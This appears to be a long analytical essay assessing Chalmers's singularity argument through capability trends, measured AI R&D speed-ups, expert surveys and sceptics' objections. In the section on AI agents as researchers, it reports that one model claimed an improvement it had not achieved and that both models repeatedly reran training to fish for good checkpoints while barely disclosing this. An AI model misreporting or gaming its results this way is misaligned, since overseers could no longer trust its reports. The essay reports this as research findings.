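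Even that comparison is weak, because games differ from general intelligence in ways that could bias the estimate in either direction. Progress in games should be quicker because fixed rules and a clear winner let programmers tell at once whether a change has helped. But far fewer people worked on computer chess than now work on AI, which should have slowed its progress. Chess also has no equivalent of AI++, since nobody has defined a player as far above the world champion as the champion is above a mouse.

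The games do provide some evidence for conclusion 1, eventual superintelligence. After passing the best humans, chess programs kept improving for about eleven years and Go programs for three, measured up to the strongest performance AI Impacts recorded. If human ability were close to a natural limit on these tasks, progress should have stopped soon after programs surpassed it.

General-purpose models can now progress quickly through much of a game's skill range. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs. These wins were at the game's base difficulty and don't show that the models play better than the best people. But the developers were mostly trying to improve the models in general, so this case is a little closer to Chalmers's subject than a chess program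 is.

### The pace of general progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models from different years on one scale by combining their scores on many benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's place on the index to its expected score. This lets researchers compare an old model with a new one even if nearly all the tests that challenged the old model are too easy for the new one.

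Epoch AI found that the best score by this measure has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature had been gaining six points a year. Record scores since September 2024 have stayed close to a straight line, so the evidence up to June 2026 indicates that the pace of progress increased and then stayed roughly constant.

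Epoch AI's data also give a rough indication of generation time. Thirteen models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and the next table splits the twelve intervals between them at June 2025.

| Period | New records | Average wait | Average gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to June 2025 | 4 | 68 days | 2.7 points | 14.6 points |
| June 2025 to June 2026 | 8 | 46 days | 1.9 points | 15.0 points |

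The intervals between records were about a third shorter in the second period, but each record was a smaller improvement, so the yearly gain hardly changed. Frequent releases can therefore make progress seem to accelerate when it barely does. The intervals also aren't generation times in Chalmers's sense, because the record passed between rival companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro held the record before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but it didn't design that model.

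The latest record fits the trend less well. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 that month. The trend predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the range. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June. A gain of 11.5 points in five months is about 27 points a year, nearly twice the trend rate. But this rate is based on only two models, each score is uncertain by several points, and Epoch AI's estimates change as new results come in. The latest score may be the start of a second acceleration, or Claude Fable 5.2 may just be an unusually good model.

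More data might not show which curve AI progress follows. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then tested how well each curve, fitted to early data, predicted later results. Three of the measures showed an acceleration, and two straight lines described them best, a steeper one for reasoning models and another for the rest. On any single measure, however, several of the accelerating curves did about as well, and these curves are close together over the past two years but diverge completely over the next twenty.

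The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three focus on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so progress in general intelligence might be slower than the index suggests.

Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, but these two numbers are arbitrary. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, which is 16% more than GPT-5. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the index would work just as well, but the difference would be 48%. Chalmers's induction needs proportional gains in intelligence, such as 10% per generation, and the index can't measure those.

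Equal gains on the index can also produce very unequal gains on a test. Suppose ten points raise a model's score on some benchmark from 50% to 90%, which multiplies its odds of a right answer by nine. If the score follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the next ten points multiply the odds by nine again and raise the score to about 99%. Progress would appear to have nearly stopped on the test, even though it was steady on the index.

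The index is still useful for comparing one period with another. If the line becomes twice as steep, it would still do so if Epoch AI moved the zero or changed the size of a point. Only a scale that stretched some parts of the range more than others could remove the bend. So "twice the earlier pace" means more than "14 points a year".

Neither statement gives a date for AI++. Another thirty years at 14 points a year would add 420 points, but neither a mouse nor an average human has a position on the scale, so nobody knows whether AI++ is 50 points away or 5,000. The index is good evidence that general progress hasn't stalled, which favours conclusions 1 and 2 but leaves conclusions 3 and 4 open.

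Epoch AI links the bend in 2024 to several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more training by trial and error and more computing power for each answer. These were mostly people's ideas, carried out with more chips. This acceleration, the largest well-established one in the record, therefore doesn't illustrate the amplification premise, which is about intelligent systems that create more intelligent ones. More staff, money and chips can produce fast progress for as long as companies can keep adding them, whereas if AI improves AI, each gain helps to produce the next.

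### AI agents as researchers

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested directly whether AI can do AI research. They asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI system teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper on that method and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

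Adjusted for the extra time it took, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the model seems to have got there by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one in its write-up. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and barely mentioned this in their write-ups, if at all. In its notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A laboratory using such agents would have to spend human time checking everything they reported.

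Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still didn't match its results, so a lack of ideas was not their only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partially reconstructing the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but stopped after several bad results.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions with no single metric to improve. The questions came from two unpublished conference papers. Each went to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the conference papers then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

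The agents mostly failed at deciding what to do next. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They asked other AI systems for reviews dozens of times and never got an acceptance, but they added caveats instead of changing direction. They finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A second model with different software repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions.

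Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, scores this low are hard to explain by bias alone. Together with the results from Epoch AI, they are evidence against machines running the loop in Chalmers's induction by themselves in mid-2026, because an agent that can't finish one good research project is unlikely to create its own successor unaided.

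These tests record a level at one time, so they give little evidence of how soon it will change. Anthropic repeats a narrower test on each new model, which has to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, so the models went from below that result to far above it in eleven months.

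Anthropic also showed its models records of research sessions, cut off just before a researcher took a wrong turn. Mythos Preview chose a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.5. This is a modest gain in the kind of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked. If judgement keeps improving more slowly than coding, judgement could determine the generation time, however quickly models write the code.

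### Measured speed-ups inside laboratories

AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone, because people can direct it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Eight times as much code produces less than eight times as much progress. If a researcher spent half her time coding, and AI now does that part eight times as fast, she finishes the same work about 1.8 times as fast. Some of the extra code may also be less useful, and Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake* notes that Anthropic called the eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement. In *When AI builds itself*, the company said that an AI system able to develop its own successor was "not there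 yet" and "not inevitable".

The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the team's main finding that, since October 2025, scores had grown at 1.9 times their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

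METR also tried to separate the causes of the acceleration, and its attempt is the closest thing in the record to a measurement of AI improving AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If that share holds for the main figure of 1.9 times the old pace, progress would have risen to about 1.2 times that pace without AI's help.

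The measurement is shaky. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where progress is probably fastest. METR also disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%.

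Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must be working if the main estimate is right. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grew no faster than before, algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both thinking and experiments, and if these count equally, thinking must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Researchers have also used up the easiest ideas sooner than they otherwise would have, so she put the speed-up by late 2026 at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up.

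Her calculation assumes that extra thinking can partly replace experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5, thinking alone couldn't double research input. An AI-driven improvement in algorithms of two to three times would then be very hard to explain, unless AI had also made experiments need less computing power or reduced the number wasted. So if METR is right about both the size and the cause of the acceleration, computing power is a weaker bottleneck than many critics suppose. At the low end of METR's estimates, the data fit a tight bottleneck just as well.

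Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) drew a similar lesson and stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Superintelligence within a year would be the most dramatic form of conclusion 4, but it requires much more than a doubled pace. As Cotra herself explains, faster progress also speeds up the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, and has to grow faster still for the pace to rise again.

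If the pace of progress doubled and then stayed constant, a century of progress at the old rate would take fifty years. If the pace started at twice the old rate and doubled every year, the same progress would take a little over five years. METR's estimate compares one year with the period before it, so it fits both cases. Measurements over the next few years could distinguish them if tests can still measure the models' abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

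## What experts expect about the intervals

Researchers have been asking experts to estimate the time from human-level AI to superintelligence since 2012, and the median answer has hardly changed. Experts think superintelligence is unlikely within two years of human-level AI, but give it at least an even chance within thirty years.

### The two-year and thirty-year answers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people, and they reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). To avoid arguments about human-level intelligence, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that such a machine would eventually exist. They then gave the probability that, within two years and within thirty years of its arrival, there would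 be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

AI Impacts put a similar question to researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses a more demanding starting point, high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The endpoint is machines that are "vastly better than humans at all professions", which AI Impacts explained as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". The table gives the median answers.

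| Survey | Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, everyone | 170 | 10% | 75% |
| 2012–13, conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| 2012–13, most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| 2016 | 213 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 281 | 10% | 60% |

Müller and Bostrom received replies from 31% of the people they invited. In 2023, AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those it reached (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and the response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher than in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions, so only a few hundred people answered this question in each survey.

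The two-year answer roughly estimates the probability of a rapid takeoff, and the thirty-year answer roughly estimates that of AI++ within decades of AI. The 2023 medians imply a 10% chance that AI++ arrives in the first two years after AI, 50% in the next 28, and 40% later or never. This split is approximate because the difference between two medians need not match any one respondent's view. The surveys don't separate "later" from "never", so they don't estimate the probability that superintelligence eventually arrives.

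A constant yearly chance of superintelligence that adds up to 60% over thirty years adds up to about 6% over the first two. The median two-year answer was only slightly higher, at 10%, so the typical respondent doesn't seem to expect superintelligence to follow quickly. A minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean two-year answer in Müller and Bostrom's survey to 19%, nearly twice the median.

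Neither question measures Chalmers's interval exactly. Müller and Bostrom's question starts close to his AI, but its endpoint is a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, which could still fall far short of AI++. The AI Impacts question starts later, at something more like AI+, and counts machines becoming vastly cheaper as sufficient. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software efficiency was doubling every three months. At that rate, if all the progress went into lower running costs, a machine would become 256 times cheaper to run in two years without becoming any more intelligent. Both questions therefore ask about changes that are easier to achieve than going from AI to AI++, yet the median probability given for such a change within two years was only 10%.

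### Opinions of the explosion argument

AI Impacts showed other respondents a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion and asked how likely it was to be "broadly correct". In this version, AI systems take over nearly all research, each improvement in AI helps produce the next, and in "less than 5 years" this feedback could make technology advance more than ten times as fast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 answers.

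| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| about even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

These figures allow opposite summaries. In 2023, 53% of respondents gave the argument about an even chance or better, and 71% gave it about an even chance or worse. Thorstad writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the hypothesis, which fits the 29% who called the argument likely or quite likely.

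The five-year limit makes this a question about speed, so someone who expected the same feedback to take twenty years should have called the argument incorrect. But the argument is only that the feedback "could" have this effect, and it is about the pace of technology, not the intelligence of machines. A world with billions of cheap human-level researchers might invent things ten times faster even if nothing in it were much more intelligent than a person.

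Respondents seemed to treat the two outcomes differently. A third group estimated the chance of a dramatic increase in the rate of technological improvement, for example tenfold, after high-level machine intelligence. Their median estimates were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, compared with 10% and 60% for vastly better machines. The 20% may be consistent with even odds on the explosion argument, because a constant yearly chance that reaches 20% in two years reaches 43% in five.

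Another answer in the 2023 survey may help explain the doubts about a quick explosion. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. People who believe this should expect less from a sudden abundance of artificial researchers. But a suspiciously large number of respondents said that halving an input would have made no difference or stopped progress altogether, so some probably misunderstood the question.

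### Forecasts since 2025

The latest answers in these surveys date from October 2023, almost a year before the first reasoning models. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and described its results in the *FAQ* as "coming soon", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one in early 2026. In a pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more informative kind of question, about how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. They asked only 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records), which is too few to represent a profession.

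Most current forecasts give a date for some milestone but don't estimate the interval after it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 poll that asked panellists when most of the panel would agree that a certain kind of commercial system existed. The system must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Given that this happens before 2100, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

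The condition matters because both groups put only an 80% chance on agreement before 2100. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' medians imply about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% several years later. A majority's agreement that a machine has arrived is also a different event from its arrival. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal criticised an earlier misreading of this panel, which treated forecasts of what panellists would say as probabilities of the events themselves.

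The milestone falls between AI and AI+ in mental work and leaves out physical work. The forecast therefore bears only on the equivalence premise.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) did commit to an interval in *AI 2027*. Their scenario goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later. The interval starts before AI in Chalmers's sense, since a machine that can do all of a company's programming may be unable to do many other jobs. It therefore covers both of his "soon after" steps and leaves less than a year for them, which is a very strong version of rapid takeoff.

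The *AI 2027* team has revised its forecasts several times. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, they calculated, the takeoff would start almost a year later than in the scenario, in late 2027, and last about a year and a half instead of one year, ending in mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the takeoff further, before counting any help from AI. A later update raised the estimate of the 2025 pace from 65% to about 75%.

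The other revisions mainly concern the start. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder", AI that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using for coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly in August. METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Unless somebody deliberately slowed progress, all of them now expected 2027 to bring a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that a company would be less willing to lose than all its human researchers.

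| Forecast | Event | Date | Part of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | agreement that AI beats most professionals at mental work | 2050, if before 2100 | arrival of AI |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | passage from automated coding to superintelligence | during 2027 | both "soon after" steps |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 | the same passage, at 65% of the pace | late 2027 to mid-2029 | both "soon after" steps |
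| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | start of AI-led research |

Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the difference between these events. An AI could take over AI research long before it could do the work of lawyers and managers. The two dates should be close together if a rapid takeoff follows, but they could be decades apart if the takeoff is slow. To compare the forecasts properly, somebody would have to ask the same people for both dates.

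Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected the revisions that followed METR's estimate and complained that people often don't specify what they are timing. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argued that such a researcher could build better AI, so systems that dominate experts in all digital work would follow quickly. This forecast relies on the feedback argument, so it is only as strong as the case for high returns to research and weak bottlenecks.

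He also thought many people revising their forecasts were catching up with evidence they should have noticed months earlier. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because so many of them were reacting to one estimate for one company. If that estimate is too high, their forecasts will tend to be wrong together. The revisions reached the general press through reports such as *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), in which experts suggested that superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. Takeoff would then take a few months if human-level AI also arrives in 2027, or several years if it arrived with an earlier model.

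### How far to trust the answers

Small changes in a question can change the answers by decades. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it called high-level machine intelligence, and asked others when machines would do the same for every occupation. The dates for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. Researchers who named a year for each probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

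The published interval questions all use the second format, with fixed periods of two and thirty years. If the chance of superintelligence accumulates at a constant rate and reaches 60% in thirty years, it reaches 50% after about 23. If AI Impacts had asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, and had found the same effect, the answer might have been 11 or 12. That would still be a slow takeoff on Bostrom's scale, but it would leave much less time to prepare.

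Selection also affects the results, especially in the oldest survey. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that about 68% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Respondents from the conferences on general AI, who were 42% of the sample, gave a median of 90% for thirty years, while the most-cited authors gave 50%. Müller and Bostrom nevertheless write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence in less than thirty years. AI Impacts took more care with selection. It wrote to every author it could find from its chosen venues, kept the invitation vague and paid participants, and only about 10% of them had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Despite these differences, the median answer for two years was 15% or lower in every group.

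AI has often reached particular milestones sooner than experts expected. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that researchers in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but that it could probably do so by 2023. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and the AI proof of it that Aaronson reported came in November 2026, three years after the survey.

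The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar mistake. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of fifteen problems. Forecasters who expected faster progress have done better. Participants in a 2025 forecasting survey had a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they were about right on the 2025 benchmarks but underestimated how fast revenue would grow.

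These errors give some reason to expect AI earlier than the typical expert does, but much less reason to expect a shorter interval afterwards. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047, but their median answers about the two and thirty years after that stayed at 10% and 60%. Chalmers's expectation in 2010 that AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100 was also compatible with any interval after it.

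Nobody has a track record of forecasting the interval. If high-level machine intelligence arrives in 2027, the two-year forecasts can be checked in 2029 and the thirty-year forecasts in 2057.

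## What sceptics concede and what they deny

Sceptics about the singularity disagree with one another about superintelligence nearly as much as they disagree with Chalmers. Some think machines will never match people, while others expect machines to become vastly more capable than people and find the prospect unremarkable.

Chalmers sorted the 26 commentaries on his paper by how doubtful they were. He counted about seven wholehearted sceptics, including the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, and three mild ones: Robin Hanson, Jesse Prinz and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts critics by their reasons, such as doubts about growth, shortages of computing power or limits on self-improvement. We have to sort critics by conclusion to tell whether they deny eventual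 superintelligence or only a rapid takeoff. In the table, "open" means that the critic has offered no argument aimed at that conclusion, whatever he may believe.

| Critic | AI++ at some time | Within centuries | Within decades of AI | Within years of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringsjord | denies | denies | denies | denies |
| McDermott | doubts | doubts | doubts | doubts |
| Plotnitsky | open | doubts | open | open |
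| Thorstad | open | open | open | denies |
| Hanson | accepts | accepts | open | open, but doubts that one machine would do it alone |

### Critics who reject the destination

Bringsjord argues from the theory of computation that ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Ordinary computers can calculate only what a Turing machine can, which is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and he argues that a system with this limit can never create one without it. He also holds that human minds exceed the limit, which would keep AI below human level for ever.

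If he is right, all four conclusions fail, regardless of their time words. Chalmers answers that the limit has little to do with intelligence as people ordinarily understand it. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all fall within it, with plenty of room above Einstein. Chalmers also finds little reason to think that human minds exceed the limit. If some natural process in the brain does, he adds, engineers might be able to use it in a machine.

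Aleksander thought that human-level AI was far off, and that designing anything more intelligent than ourselves would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that this distance counts against human-level AI within years, and perhaps decades, but not within centuries. He also doubted that designers need complete self-knowledge, because machine learning might take a quite different route from human intelligence. Recent progress supports him. Nobody had a complete psychology when developers trained the models that now prove famous theorems, and Genewein and colleagues also mention that AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A critic who still denies that machines can reach human level has to name the abilities they lack, such as reliable perception or research judgement, and explain why machines will not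 gain them.

McDermott is harder to classify. By Chalmers's account, he allows that there could be hundreds of AI+ systems but sees little reason to think that AI++ is possible. He therefore accepts superhuman machines but doubts even the weakest of the four conclusions. Chalmers replies that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the highest possible intelligence. This is a good reason to think that AI++ is possible, but not to think that people or machines can build it.

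Several commentators objected to the concept of intelligence itself. Dennett thought any measure people devise would be too centred on humans, and Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought AI would lack understanding, and Chalmers responds by running the argument again with "understanding" in place of "intelligence".

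Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, raise a sharper version of this worry. Levels of intelligence might have only an order, like finishing places in a race without recorded times, so that we could know one system is ahead of another but not by how much. Multiplying a level by 1.1 would then be meaningless, and so would the proportionality thesis. AI++ would be undefined too, because its definition compares the size of two gaps. AI+ would still be defined, since it requires only that a machine rank above the most intelligent human. Someone who holds this view could accept that AI+ will arrive next year and still find all four conclusions meaningless.

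Prinz isn't in the table because he expects a defeater, and all four conclusions hold only if there are no defeaters. He can accept all four and still predict that AI++ will never exist. Bales and colleagues point out that this kind of scepticism may offer little comfort, since a disaster bad enough to end technological progress permanently would itself be a global catastrophe.

*Making AI Inevitable* distinguishes "weak" sceptics, who make long-term predictions of their own but dispute the rate of growth, from "strong" sceptics, who think nobody can usefully make such predictions. It counts the philosopher Margaret Boden as a strong sceptic because in 2018 she stressed how many obstacles stand between existing AI and general intelligence. A strong sceptic has no grounds for saying whether AI++ will take years or centuries.

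### Hanson's claim that AI++ is nothing new

Hanson's 2012 commentary begins by agreeing with Chalmers. Within centuries, he wrote, civilisation should have vastly greater mental capacities, surely in total and probably in individual creatures and devices as well. His complaint was that this follows from simply extending past growth, so Chalmers's premises about AI add very little. He gave these figures for the past:

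| Era | What grew | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | population | about 100,000 years |
| Farming | population and the economy that fed it | about 1,000 years |
| Industry, over the last century | the world economy | about 15 years |

In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, Hanson called the acceleration of economic growth "lumpy". Growth became about 100 times as fast with farming and about 67 times as fast again with industry. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every few months or less. He also thought the industrial era had already lasted for more doublings than either earlier era, so a new era, if one is coming, should start within a century or so.

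Hanson expects fast change. If the economy doubled every three months, it would grow a hundredfold in 20 months. But he disputes Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a single machine suddenly outgrows everybody else. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also puts AI at least a century away and perhaps several. That now looks much too long for many kinds of mental work, but even if it were right, it would not contradict Chalmers's stipulated timeframe.

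Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored "the crucial temporal element in the conclusion", since three centuries of rising IQ scores would produce AI+ at best. On culture and the economy, Hanson himself had said that civilisation took about 100,000 years to put us as far beyond our ancestors at many mental tasks as they were beyond a mouse. Growth would have to become enormously faster to produce the same change within centuries, and Chalmers wrote that Hanson gave no argument that it would.

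Chalmers is right about IQ, but less fair to Hanson about the economy. By Hanson's figures, the economy doubled about once under foraging, five times under farming and seven times in the last century of industry. That makes 13 doublings in the last 100,000 years, plus probably a few more in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, for which he gives no rate. If it kept doubling every 15 years, it would double 20 times in the next 300. So if doublings are the right measure, most of the speed-up that Chalmers asked for has already happened, and growth only has to continue at its present rate.

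Hanson's case relies on economic doublings, which may be the wrong measure. Twenty doublings make an economy about a million times larger, but much of that growth could come from more people and more machines of the same ability. A city of ten million produces far more than a village, but nobody in it is as far beyond a villager in intelligence as a villager is beyond a mouse. Hanson answers that the benefits Chalmers hopes for, such as cures for all diseases and an end to poverty, depend on the capacity of the whole civilisation. That may be so, but the claim about AI++ concerns how intelligent particular systems will be, and population and output figures give little evidence about that.

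Chalmers's own position is also weaker than his reply to Hanson suggests. The reply depends on the time limit in his conclusion, because ordinary growth might well reach AI++ eventually, but his induction doesn't establish that limit. Both he and Hanson therefore need a further premise about pace. Hanson's at least comes from measured growth, although only two past jumps are thin evidence for a third.

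Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the generality of Chalmers's argument was "illusory". Chalmers spoke of centuries, but his explanation of why familiar ways of managing conflict between generations would fail assumed a gap in power that Hanson thought made sense only if one machine rapidly pulled ahead of the rest. Hanson recommended comparing the speeds of two processes instead of asking whether something will happen "soon". A cancer patient, for example, needs someone to find a cure before the disease kills, so a cancer that progresses ten times faster may be no worse if research goes a hundred times faster.

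### What Thorstad's case leaves standing

David Thorstad disputes the speed of takeoff much more directly than Hanson does. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he grants "for the sake of argument" that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may come close to the human level, which is less than granting that they may exceed it. He denies that intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people orders of magnitude behind.

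Earlier critics, he says, mostly questioned the concept of intelligence or denied that human-level AI would come any time soon. He grants these points, which makes his case harder to dismiss, because a reader can be optimistic about AI and still accept his objections to explosive growth. Granting them also limits what he can claim to have refuted. Several kinds of growth would bring AI++ without accelerating in percentage terms. In the next table, AI++ again means a hundredfold increase, and years are counted from human-level AI.

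| Growth in machine intelligence | Time to AI++ | Strongest conclusion satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| adds a third of the human level every year | 297 years | within centuries |
| 2% a year | 233 years | within centuries |
| 10% a year, levelling off at 50 times the human level | never | none |
| 10% a year, levelling off at 200 times | 56 years | within decades of AI |
| 10% a year, levelling off at 1,000 times | 49 years | within decades of AI |
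| doubles every two years | 13 years | within decades of AI |
| doubles every four months | 2.2 years | within years of AI |

The 2% rate is Thorstad's own example of exponential growth that is too slow for an intelligence explosion. Growth at that rate would still produce AI++ within the "centuries" Chalmers allows, if AI itself arrives early enough.

How much Thorstad denies depends on what he means by "accelerating". In the paper, he describes the hypothesis as requiring sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth. In a later interview, he said that accelerating growth typically means hyperbolic growth, in which case he doesn't dispute most of the table. But even if he rules out all sustained exponential growth, he doesn't rule out the first row, a linear gain of a third of the human level every year, which reaches AI++ in about three centuries.

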